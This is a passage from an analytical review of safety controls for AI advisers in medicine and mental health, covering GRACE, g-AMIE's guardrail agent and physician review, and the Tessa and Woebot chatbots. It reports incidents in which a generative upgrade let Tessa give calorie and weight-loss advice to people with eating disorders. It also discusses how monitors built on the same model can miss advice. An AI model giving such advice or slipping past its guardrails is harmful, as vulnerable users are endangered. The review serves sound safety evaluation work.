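ADMITBench is also an offline evaluator. It tests recommendations on prepared cases but does not check a working adviser's recommendations before they reach an operator. An adviser that passed every case could still give unacceptable advice in use.

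A plant could try to use the gates as an output check by running them before the advice reaches the operator. Any simulation would have to finish while the operator still had time to act. As with the medicines adviser, the plant would also have to build the operator's message from the record that passed the gates, not from the model's original text.

### Who writes the scope, and what happens to a blocked output

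| | Governed APA | LATTICE | ADMITBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the scope | The company, in its compliance policy | The organisation that deploys the agent | Engineers who write the plant profile |
| When the system applies it | After the model's proposal, before the level takes effect | After the planner's proposal, before the action | In offline tests |
| What happens to an output that fails | The system raises it to the minimum | The system blocks it or sends it to a person | It gets no overall score |

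All three check what the model has proposed, but they draw the facts for the check from different sources. Governed APA calculates its minimum from the employee's record, which the model can't change. Misra and colleagues similarly insist that evidence should be trusted because of its source, not because the model's output says it is reliable. In the 4,000-trajectory test, LATTICE depended on the planner for at least one important fact. Persuasive model output could not mislead the checks in Governed APA and ADMITBench, but a wrong employee record or plant profile still would.

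A system can also respond to a blocked output by asking the model again. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), an earlier study of faults in the same type of reactor, the system retries up to a fixed limit and then switches to a deterministic fallback. The study counts a run that ends in the fallback as a failure even if the plant keeps operating, which is a good way to measure what the model contributes. If Calboreanu had counted escalations as failures, AEGIS, which had a false-allow rate of zero, would also have had a success rate of zero.

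The right response to a blocked output also depends on what happens during the delay. If Governed APA sends a case to a person unnecessarily, a new employee may wait another day for access. An overheating reactor, however, can keep getting hotter while someone reviews a withheld flow reduction. At T4, ADMITBench lets a plant profile count a dangerous delay as a failure. A live system for such a plant would need a fallback that is safe to carry out immediately, because doing nothing may be outside S(x).

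## GRACE and g-AMIE: health advisers with a scope at the start and a check at the end

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents GRACE, an architecture that derives the permitted kinds of action, lets an AI system choose among them, and checks the choice before it takes effect. The paper illustrates this with a therapy chatbot whose patient says he is about to hurt himself, a case where doing nothing can be the wrong response. g-AMIE, Google's medical interviewing system, also has limits at the start and checks at the end. Its instructions forbid individual medical advice, a second model screens each message, and a physician approves any diagnosis or treatment plan before the patient sees it.

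### From reasons to permitted actions

GRACE stands for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt. Jahn and colleagues designed it because most AI systems use one trained model both to pursue a goal and to respect ethical limits, so nobody can inspect, challenge or test the ethical part separately. GRACE divides the work among three modules.

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Moral Module | Derives the permitted kinds of action from explicit reasons |
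| Decision-Making Module | Contains the original AI system, which proposes a specific action |
| Guard | Passes the proposal if it fits a permitted kind of action, and otherwise blocks it |

With o for the latest observation and Φ for the permitted kinds of action, the steps are

Φ = MoralModule(o)

a<sub>proposed</sub> = DecisionMakingModule(Φ, o)

a = Guard(a<sub>proposed</sub>, Φ, o).

The paper uses "macro action type" for a kind of action, such as reporting a risk of harm, and "primitive action" for a specific step, such as dialling one phone number. Ethical rules are usually about kinds of action, so the Guard has to decide whether a specific step counts as one of the permitted kinds.

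S(x) is then the set of specific actions that fit at least one kind in Φ. GRACE computes Φ first and passes it to the Decision-Making Module as information, but the module can still propose an action outside Φ. Only the Guard enforces the limit, so GRACE is an output check rather than a prior restriction. GRACE gives the model the scope, whereas Governed APA leaves its minimum level out of the prompt.

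The Moral Module's rules link facts to the kinds of action they favour. When two rules conflict, the system follows the one with priority, but the other stays in force for future cases. Jahn and colleagues take this approach from the philosopher John Horty's work on default logic. A Moral Advisor, who may be a human supervisor or an expert committee, comments on the system's mistakes, and the Moral Module turns the comments into new rules.

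### A patient who asks for no intervention

The paper's example is a hypothetical therapy assistant called TherapAI. It starts with the first two rules below and learns the third.

| Rule | Formal version | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | D(X) → φ<sub>P</sub>(X) | If X is private information, protect it |
| Wishes | W(X) → φ<sub>F</sub>(X) | If the patient expresses a wish X, follow it |
| Harm | F(X) → φ<sub>R</sub>(X) | If a risk of harm X is foreseeable, report it |

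The wishes rule has priority over the privacy rule. A depressed patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." He hasn't asked for anything, so the wishes rule doesn't apply. The privacy rule does, because his location is private, and it permits only actions that protect his location. The assistant therefore can't tell the emergency services where he is. It does nothing, and the Guard approves because this doesn't reveal any private information.

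Safety dominance holds in this exchange, but the patient gets no help. The Moral Advisor then objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk. The Moral Module adds the harm rule and gives it priority over every rule that applied in the criticised case, here only the privacy rule.

The assistant later receives the same message with a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply. The harm rule overrides the privacy rule but conflicts with the wishes rule, and neither of those two has priority. Φ therefore contains two kinds of action, reporting the risk and respecting the patient's wish, and the Decision-Making Module has to choose between them. It may consider how likely the patient is to act and whether an intervention could succeed. In the paper, it decides to call for help, and the Guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

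In this example, GRACE leaves the most important decision to the component it is supposed to constrain. If the Decision-Making Module had chosen to respect the patient's wish, the Guard would have let it do nothing. Jahn and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because a neural network can judge details that the rules leave out. That is reasonable when both options are acceptable, but a clinical board would probably not want a language model to decide whether to act on an explicit statement of self-harm.

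The board could settle the conflict in advance by giving the harm rule priority over the wishes rule. The assistant would then have to report every foreseeable risk, whatever the patient wanted, so the effect would depend on what counts as foreseeable. Patients might stop confiding in the assistant if a passing dark thought counted, but if only a stated plan did, the assistant would miss patients who hint at one.

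Learning priorities from criticism is risky in this setting because the Moral Advisor objects only after somebody has been harmed or nearly harmed. The board could instead use a program to list every pair of rules that can conflict but has no priority set between them. Three rules make three pairs, and 30 rules make only 435.

The definition of the Guard also has a gap, because an action needs to fit only one permitted kind. In the second exchange, the harm rule removes the privacy rule from Φ, since reporting the risk means revealing the location. If the assistant decides not to intervene, it no longer has a reason to reveal the location, but the Guard as defined would still pass an action that left the patient alone and sent his location to an advertiser. To close this gap, the Guard would have to check the action against both the chosen kind and every rule compatible with that kind.

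### What supports GRACE so far

Jahn and colleagues define the modules and work through the therapy example by hand, but they don't prove a theorem about the Guard. They argue that explicit rules make formal verification and statistical guarantees possible, but acknowledge that the strength of any guarantee depends on the application. A program can check exactly whether a phone number belongs to an emergency service, but it can't check as reliably whether a comforting reply also discourages a patient from seeking help. Where an exact check over several steps is possible, the Guard may amount to a shield of the kind used in reinforcement learning.

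The paper reports no test results either. It cites two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and leaves the evaluation to future work. The planned tests would measure how much the moral rules reduce performance, how reliably the system follows them, and whether it can learn from real human advisers. Jahn and colleagues also stress that, in using therapy as an example, they are not endorsing premature use of AI in psychotherapy.

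The most fragile step is interpreting the patient's message, which happens before any rule applies. The Moral Module uses logic, but patients write in ordinary language, so the system has to determine whether a message such as "It will all be over tonight" makes harm foreseeable. If it misses the harm, the harm rule never applies. The Guard then compares the assistant's silence with an incomplete Φ and approves it. A verifier fails in the same way when it relies on the same misread age as the governance layer.

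*SOMA* (Mueller, 2026), a conceptual framework for consumer apps that give advice on preventing illness, also puts the limits first. Its safety boundary is "structurally prior to all guidance outputs", and neither users nor the component that learns from their data can override it. A separate boundary identifies symptoms that need professional evaluation. Mueller proposes five hypotheses for future tests but states that SOMA has no empirical validation, so the paper offers no evidence yet that the safety boundary would hold in a working app.

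### g-AMIE: a medical interview without advice

g-AMIE exists as working software, and Google's researchers have compared it with clinicians. It is a version of AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, and the "g" stands for "guardrailed". Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, designed it to interview patients by text while leaving medical decisions to a physician.

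During the interview, g-AMIE may not give individualised medical advice. Such advice includes any diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, and any recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a medicine, a test, a referral or a lifestyle change. g-AMIE can ask how long a pain lasts, but it can't suggest what might be causing it.

The system uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, in several roles. A dialogue agent first takes a general history. It then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to narrow them down. Finally, it summarises what the patient has said, invites corrections and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

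The dialogue agent's prompt includes its list of possible diagnoses, which it must not reveal. A prior restriction could let the model choose only from approved questions. This would prevent it from naming a diagnosis, but it would also limit the interview to questions written in advance.

Vedadi and colleagues recognise that instructions alone are not enough, particularly when a worried patient presses for an answer. A guardrail agent screens every message before the patient sees it. If it detects medical advice, it rewrites the message, up to three times. The paper does not describe a fixed fallback for messages that still fail after the third rewrite. Safety dominance would require one, such as a standard sentence saying that a physician will answer the question.

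After the interview, another agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical record with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees the note, the draft and the full transcript in an interface called the clinician cockpit. They can edit the note and draft, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

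| Layer | What it controls | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the dialogue agent | Advice during the interview | Model judgement |
| Guardrail agent | Advice during the interview | Model judgement |
| Constrained decoding | The structure of the SOAP note | Hard restriction on form only |
| Physician's approval | Release of the diagnosis and plan | Hard restriction on release, human judgement of content |

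The constrained decoding can ensure that the note has a section for allergies, but not that the allergies listed there are correct. It doesn't apply to the interview, and the researchers left the patient message unconstrained so that it would sound natural.

Physician approval is a stronger control, provided that the software cannot send the draft any other way. This part of g-AMIE has safety dominance by design if S(x) means "messages that a physician has approved", but if S(x) means "medically appropriate messages", the guarantee also requires that the physician never approves an inappropriate one.

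The two strongest controls therefore don't keep advice out of the interview. By the time a physician reads the transcript, the patient has already read any advice that got past the guardrail agent.

### How accurate the guardrail agent is

To test the guardrail agent, Vedadi and colleagues used 100 conversations from an earlier AMIE study, with 1,309 turns. Three medical students labelled whether each turn contained individual advice, with 80% agreement. The final labels came from the two who agreed most often. The agent's accuracy against these labels was 95.96%.

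That is a good result for such a vague category, but accuracy combines false passes with false blocks, and the paper doesn't report them separately. The researchers had also tuned the agent's prompt on labelled turns from the same conversations, so its accuracy may be lower on new ones. With a 4% error rate, 13 turns per conversation and independent errors, about 42% of conversations would contain at least one wrong decision, though many of those errors would be harmless false blocks.

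### The simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues then ran a randomised study, modelled on medical schools' practical examinations, in which patient actors played 60 scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario three times by text, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same limits as g-AMIE and write the same kind of note.

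The control groups had 20 physicians with a median of 4.5 years in practice, ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the notes from all three groups without knowing which came from g-AMIE. Another 19 physicians rated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations that stayed within the limits | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
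| Listed warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

g-AMIE stayed within the limits in 54 of 60 consultations. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 95%. A single evaluator judged each consultation, and none of g-AMIE's fell into the most serious category, "definitely contains" advice. The corresponding figures were 5% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 15% for physicians.

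Some of the uncertain cases were minor. In one, g-AMIE told an actor playing a patient that keeping a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. This counts as advice under a strict reading of the definition, but it seems unlikely to do much harm. When another actor asked whether the symptoms could be cancer, g-AMIE declined to discuss possible diagnoses. By contrast, before the reviewing physician had approved the plan, one physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that he would order blood work because her dose needed adjusting.

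g-AMIE received higher quality ratings on most measures, and the actors also preferred talking to it. An automated rater supplied the diagnostic accuracy figures, but human evaluators also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses more highly. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better at recommending suitable follow-up.

The comparison shows how well g-AMIE does this particular job, but it is weak evidence of how clinicians perform in practice. Physicians learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis and usually share their conclusions with the patient. Those in the study had no training in withholding conclusions or in this form of text consultation, which probably explains part of their low score. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of clinicians' normal performance.

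Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than conducting a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so the saving is less certain than if both had been measured in the same trial. Physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes. Counting the follow-up consultations that reviewers requested in 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases would reduce the saving.

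### What the physician's review adds

A physician is a very different kind of verifier from a language model, and the physicians' review caught some errors. g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details at about the same rate as the clinicians' notes, and the researchers found that reviewers consistently corrected them. Reviewers also often added tests or recommended more urgent care.

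But these edits didn't reliably improve the result. In independent ratings of g-AMIE's diagnoses, the reviewers' edits made 4 of 60 better and 13 worse, and left the other 43 about the same. Evaluators also judged that reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

There are several possible explanations. g-AMIE's diagnoses were often good already, so the reviewers had more room to make them worse than to improve them. Reviewers and evaluators may have disagreed about what good care required, since the scenarios didn't specify which clinic or hospital the patient was using. The reviewers also had no special training for the task. Practice and a more realistic setting might make review more useful, but the study gives no reason to treat physician approval as reliable evidence of medical quality.

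The reviewers' tools also limited them to sending the message or requesting a follow-up, though several wanted to call the patient, order tests or arrange emergency care. In interviews, they described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for patients, colleagues and billing departments at once. A tired physician with a long queue might approve more drafts without reading the transcript.

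That would matter in cases like the one where g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. If the patient mentioned the pain during the interview, a physician could find it in the transcript but not in the note. If g-AMIE never asks about a symptom and the patient doesn't volunteer it, neither the transcript nor the note will include it. g-AMIE covered only 64.2% of the listed warning signs, although even a good clinician wouldn't be expected to ask about all of them.

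Another drawback is delay, because g-AMIE's physicians review cases after the interview. That suits a patient with long-standing indigestion but not one with crushing chest pain. Read literally, the ban on individual advice even prevents g-AMIE from telling the patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. A system like this needs a fixed emergency message that it can send without waiting for a physician.

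### A trial with real patients

A later trial tested AMIE with real patients, but without g-AMIE's limits. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who had booked urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Each chatted with a newer version of AMIE up to five days before the appointment. AMIE told the patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician, which g-AMIE's rules would have forbidden.

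A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, if the chat caused serious distress, if there was potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked. None had to be stopped. After each chat, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

No chats were stopped, which is encouraging, but a true stop rate of 3% would still produce no stops in 100 chats about 5% of the time. The clinic had also screened out patients with emergencies, mental health complaints or known pregnancies, so the result doesn't show how AMIE would handle the people most likely to need an intervention.

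AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from medical records eight weeks later, in 90% of cases. Evaluators who didn't know the source found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians', but the clinicians had received AMIE's list before the appointment, so their diagnoses were not independent of it. The clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's.

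Live supervision can prevent harm that a later review would find only after it happened, but it needs a physician for every chat, which removes the time saving g-AMIE was designed to provide. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise used by Mo, a chat service from the telehealth platform Alan. A general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit them or take over the conversation.

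Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Google has since confirmed that the study is under way. A trial of g-AMIE's central idea would need to measure how often advice reaches real patients during the interview and how often physician review prevents a harmful decision afterwards.

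### When both layers use a language model

In g-AMIE, the dialogue agent and the guardrail agent both run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the guardrail agent can still help. It has only one task and doesn't have to keep a worried patient happy, so it may catch advice that the dialogue agent gave under pressure. It can also catch occasional slips, because a model that makes a mistake once may not repeat it when checking the message.

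It helps much less when the model misunderstands what counts as advice. Let A mean that the dialogue agent drafts advice, and B that the guardrail agent misses it. The chance that advice reaches the patient is

P(A) × P(B | A).

The important number is P(B | A), the rate at which the guardrail agent misses advice that g-AMIE's dialogue agent drafts. The 95.96% accuracy figure comes from an earlier version of AMIE that was free to give diagnoses, so much of the advice in the test was probably easy to recognise. g-AMIE's instructions should prevent most of the obvious advice, leaving the guardrail agent with a larger share of borderline remarks.

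Suppose that the guardrail agent misses 2% of obvious advice and 80% of borderline advice. In a test set of 100 pieces of advice, 90 of them obvious, it misses about 10. In use, if the instructions prevent most obvious advice, perhaps only 10 of every 100 pieces it checks are obvious, and it misses about 72. These invented figures show how a good first layer can make the second look far more reliable in testing than it is in use.

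In the g-AMIE study, the researchers also used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate whether each consultation contained advice, and its ratings favoured g-AMIE over the clinicians more strongly than the human evaluators' ratings did. This fits the concern, because it would be expected if the same model wrote, screened and rated the messages by the same standard for what counts as advice. It isn't proof, because a human evaluator could also have been too strict.

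The study didn't test g-AMIE without its guardrail agent, so it can't show how much that agent contributed to the 90.0%. Researchers could find out by keeping every message the dialogue agent drafted, asking clinicians to label the drafts, and counting how many pieces of advice the guardrail agent removed. They could repeat the test with a different model as the guardrail. If the two models missed different messages, using both would be worthwhile.

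### When both layers rely on the same account of the patient

With a physician in place of the second model, the adviser and the checker no longer share a model, but g-AMIE's physician still reads the same conversation that the model used, including any gaps. In Boston, the patient later attended an appointment, where the clinician could ask new questions and, if the visit was in person, examine the patient. This new information is probably worth more than another reader of the same transcript.

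GRACE would benefit from the same kind of independence. If the Guard searched for signs of self-harm itself, it could flag a risk that the Moral Module had missed, provided it was designed to check Φ as well as enforce it. A human crisis counsellor who spoke to the patient could do more, because she could ask what he meant by "It will all be over tonight".

A pharmacist reviewing the medicines adviser's drafts would probably approve a dose based on a misread age if she saw only the governance layer's record. If she also saw the parent's original message, she would have a good chance of noticing the error, unless the parent had mistyped the age.

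## Tessa and Woebot: scripted replies against generated ones

A prior restriction is strictest when people have written and approved every sentence a chatbot can send. g-AMIE composes its own questions, so a second model has to screen them. A scripted chatbot doesn't need this screening, because its S(x) is a list of finished messages and the software only picks one. Two mental-health programs, Tessa and Woebot, started with scripted replies, and their companies later tried generated ones.

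### Tessa's script and its trial

The chatbot Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online course for preventing eating disorders. Women got more from the course when a human moderator encouraged them, but moderators cost too much for a program meant to reach many people. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe how they wrote Tessa to do part of the moderator's job. Tessa took women aged 18 to 30 through eight conversations in a fixed order, on subjects such as advertising, critical comments and bingeing. It ran on a platform owned by X2AI, a company later renamed Cass.

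Tessa used an AI algorithm to classify a user's message as positive, negative or unsure, then sent the reply written for that class. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* therefore argues that Tessa was not truly rule-based. That may be a fair use of the term, but it doesn't affect safety dominance, because the algorithm could only choose among prewritten replies, just as the medicines adviser's model can only return the number of an approved option.

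*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a randomised trial of the scripted chatbot. The researchers assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months.

| Outcome, compared with the waiting list | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | Fell more (d = −0.20) | Fell more (d = −0.19) |
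| Overall eating disorder symptoms | Fell more (d = −0.29) | No significant difference |
| Acceptance of thinness as an ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of not developing an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 times as high (1.26 to 3.59) |

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A d of 0.20 is small. It means the average woman using Tessa improved more than about 58% of the women on the waiting list. The last row is more impressive. If 80% of the waiting list had stayed free of an eating disorder for six months, odds 2.13 times as high would mean that nearly 90% of the chatbot group had done so.

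The trial is good evidence that a fixed script can help people. But it compared the script with a waiting list, which offers no help, so it doesn't show whether a human moderator or a chatbot with generated replies would have done better.

### A permitted reply at the wrong moment

Chan and colleagues reviewed 52,129 messages from 2,409 users, along with Tessa's scripted replies, and found that the most common problem was messages nobody had anticipated.

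One prompt asked users when they had felt best about their bodies. A user said it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that she could recognise a moment of confidence, and offered to help her feel that good more often. Another prompt asked for a small healthy-eating goal. When a user wrote "Don't eat", Tessa told her to pat herself on the back.

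Both replies were in S(x). The researchers had written them, and they suit most answers to those questions. They were harmful only because of what the user had just said. S(x) depended on the question Tessa had asked, but hardly at all on the user's answer.

The researchers replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and used the classifier to send different replies to negative messages. After the eating-goal question, Tessa now thanked the user for taking the time to think about it. Because this reply had to be safe after any message, it couldn't respond to much of what the user wrote. It no longer praised "Don't eat", but it didn't challenge it either, as a moderator surely would.

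Other replies were merely irrelevant. When a user asked how to follow a piece of advice, Tessa said it didn't know yet and repeated the advice. Another user, asked how she might avoid negative talk about her body, wrote that she would recognise she was "only hurting myself with these conversations". The words "hurting myself" triggered the platform's crisis module, and Tessa asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but the conversation looped until she wrote "I broke the bot" and left. She did not return. The researchers kept the crisis module on anyway because it might detect a real crisis.

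Fixing the script took fairly little work. Seven reviewers spent at most 60 hours between them reading transcripts over six months. They found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user comments from March 10, 2020 onwards, when many of the changes were in place. They had no scoring guide, though, and did not measure whether the changes made the program more effective.

Some changes introduced new faults. After the team added a reminder for users who hadn't entered an ID, some people could no longer unsubscribe. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing transcripts regularly even when a program is supposedly finished.

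### How Tessa began to give weight-loss advice

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, funded Tessa's development and later offered the chatbot to the public, with Cass operating it free of charge. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), which draws on interviews and emails, Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said the company changed Tessa in 2022 as part of a "systems upgrade". The upgrade included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could now send replies that nobody had written or approved.

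In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its suggestions included resources for "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, Tessa told her she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

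Global News reports that Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got some of the same advice when she tried Tessa. According to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* (Becker's Behavioral Health), which relays a Washington Post report, Tessa also suggested weekly weighing and measuring body fat with skinfold calipers, though it warned against rapid weight loss and recommended professional advice. Some users told BBC News (2023) or wrote online that Tessa kept giving dieting advice after they mentioned an eating disorder.

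Much of this would be ordinary advice for a healthy adult who wanted to lose weight, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, so the developers had kept it out of the script.

NEDA first dismissed Maxwell's claims, then deleted its statement, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots. This was less than a week after NEDA announced that Tessa would replace its helpline staff, according to Morris (2023) in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that people had conflated two separate decisions, closing the helpline and promoting Tessa.

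### Who knew about the change

Tessa had already drawn a complaint in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over a bag of chips. The wording was quickly removed, but Cass and the people who commissioned and built Tessa disagree about much, including where the wording came from.

| Point in dispute | Rauws, for Cass | NEDA or the researchers |
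|---|---|---|
| Did NEDA agree to the generative feature? | Yes, it was part of the contract | Thompson says Cass never told NEDA, which would have refused |
| Where did the snack advice come from? | Tessa's script | Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it |
| Did NEDA report a generated answer that broke its guidelines earlier in 2023? | Yes, and Cass dealt with it at once | Thompson doesn't know which incident he means |

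Thompson told TheWrap, in *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, that Cass had agreed to run the program with "zero opportunity for generative programming". Only the contract could settle whether it had. Both sides could be right about the snack advice, because Tessa shared a platform with modules that X2AI had written for other purposes. If the advice came from those modules, users were receiving scripted text that the eating disorder specialists had never approved.

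Thompson also said that Cass had seen unusual activity suggesting an attack by malicious users or bots, according to a VentureBeat report copied in the AI Incident Database. An attack would explain little, since Maxwell began with an ordinary question and Conason independently got similar advice. A closed list would have prevented an attacker from obtaining calorie targets, because no approved message contained them.

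Nobody outside the two organisations knows how many people received the advice. Thompson put the number of users at 5,289 in her email to VentureBeat and at more than 2,500 in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2023). She said NEDA had not seen such replies before, which is reassuring only if someone was reading the transcripts.

### Noticing that a restriction has gone

Fitzsimmons-Craft said of the original Tessa that, by design, "it couldn't go off the rails", which was true of the version her team tested. The upgrade kept the approved replies but added a second source of messages, which could bypass the layer. The trial's results therefore no longer applied to the product, although it kept the same name and program.

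This kind of change is easy to detect in a scripted chatbot. A program can compare each message sent with the approved list, allowing for details such as the user's name, and report any mismatch without interpreting what the message means. To run this check reliably, NEDA would have needed its own copy of the list and direct access to the transcripts, because an upgrade at Cass could also have removed a check that ran inside Cass's software.

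To protect even the first user who would have received a generated reply, the comparison would have to run before delivery.

### Woebot's trial of generated replies

Woebot is a chatbot that guides users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as questioning a negative thought. An early trial, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, found that depression fell more among students who used it for two weeks than among students who received only information. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* concludes that the commercial app probably always relied on scripts.

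The company did test a generative version, openly and with safeguards. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 US adults to use either this version or a rules-based one for two weeks in late 2023. They excluded anyone who planned or intended to kill themselves, or had attempted suicide in the past year.

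The generative version had guardrails at three stages.

| Stage | What the guardrails did |
|---|---|
| Before the model received a message | One classifier looked for signs that users might harm themselves or others. Such messages never reached the model, and the app offered helplines instead. Another classifier redirected off-topic messages. |
| In the prompt | Instructions told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions. |
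| After the model wrote a reply | A program checked the format and looked for banned words. Microsoft's content filter looked for harmful material such as hate and self-harm language. |

These guardrails don't provide safety dominance, because only the model's instructions guarded against medical advice given in polite language without a banned word. The app limited the opportunities for such advice by having the model write replies within a few set exercises instead of holding an open conversation.

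| Result | Generative version (81 people) | Rules-based version (79 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or device-related adverse events | 0 | 0 |
| Users with no concerning language detected | 75% | 83% |
| Average satisfaction, on a scale from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Average bond with the chatbot at the end, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems that Woebot understood correctly | 98% (286 of 292) | 69% (178 of 258) |

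The "accuracy" figure in the last row is how often users agreed with Woebot's summary of the problem they had described. Woebot asked them whether the summary was right, and two reviewers counted how often they agreed. The figure therefore measures whether people felt understood, not the quality of Woebot's advice.

Users seem to have had trouble telling the versions apart. In the generative group, 66% correctly identified their version, compared with 34% in the rules-based group. If everyone else named the other version, about two-thirds of each group believed they were talking to the generative one.

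### What a trial of 160 people can detect

Campellone and colleagues did not choose the sample size to detect differences between the groups, and they warn against firm conclusions. How much this matters depends on the size of the difference.

The gap in understanding is too large to dismiss as chance. Each person described several problems, so the descriptions aren't independent. But even if each person counted only once, the 29-point gap would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18 to 40 points. The gap is the trial's best evidence that scripts have a drawback.

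With groups of this size, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in satisfaction of about 0.44 standard deviations, or 2.7 points on the scale. Tessa's effect on weight concerns was less than half as large in standard deviations, and a trial would need about 785 people to have the same chance of detecting an effect that small. The similar satisfaction scores therefore rule out a very large difference, but not a modest one.

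The trial's evidence is weakest on rare harms. If the generated replies caused a serious adverse event in 3.6% of users, a group of 81 would have no such events about 5% of the time.

After the trial, the researchers reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found no violations of the guardrails. This would put the violation rate below about 0.14% with 95% confidence if the replies were independent, but they weren't, because they came from only 81 people. All the researchers worked for Woebot Health, and an outside team might have judged some replies more strictly.

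Four replies passed the review even though the researchers considered them undesirable. In three, Woebot replied in Spanish to a user who had written in Spanish. The researchers write in the results section that none of the four broke a guardrail, but in the discussion they call the three Spanish replies a "guardrail break". In the fourth, a user wrote only "hungover", and Woebot replied that a hangover often comes from drinking too much, "and that can mean having a good time and creating memories".

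That reply could seriously harm someone with a drinking problem. It is the same kind of error as Tessa's praise for "Don't eat", a friendly response that breaks no rule but is wrong for the person reading it. Such errors were rare among the generated replies in this trial, but nobody had read this one before the user did. A scriptwriter who finds a bad reply can at least remove it for everyone.

### Why Woebot closed

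HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that Woebot Health emailed users in April 2025 to say it would retire the app on June 30. In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, the founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (2025) that the reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. These were already a problem before the company began working on generative AI. The FDA had also given no guidance on how to test products based on LLMs, which added to the uncertainty. Nine people stayed on to develop a new product that would not need the FDA's approval.

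*Toward a Living Meta-Framework* also presents the closure as a sign that the market prefers generative systems. That may be true, but Darcy gave a different reason. By her account, regulation was expensive for the scripted product too, so approving every sentence in advance did not spare the company the cost of proving that the product worked.

The FDA has since taken up the question but has not settled it. An advisory committee discussed generative mental-health products in November 2025, including what evidence their makers should provide, according to *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (National Law Review, 2026). *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026 and asked for comments.

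### Few direct comparisons

Woebot's trial is unusual because it compares scripted and generated replies within the same product. In their review of chatbots for depression and anxiety, *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) note that few studies compare the two directly. Comparing results across separate trials is a poor substitute, because the programs also differ in length, structure and how often people use them.

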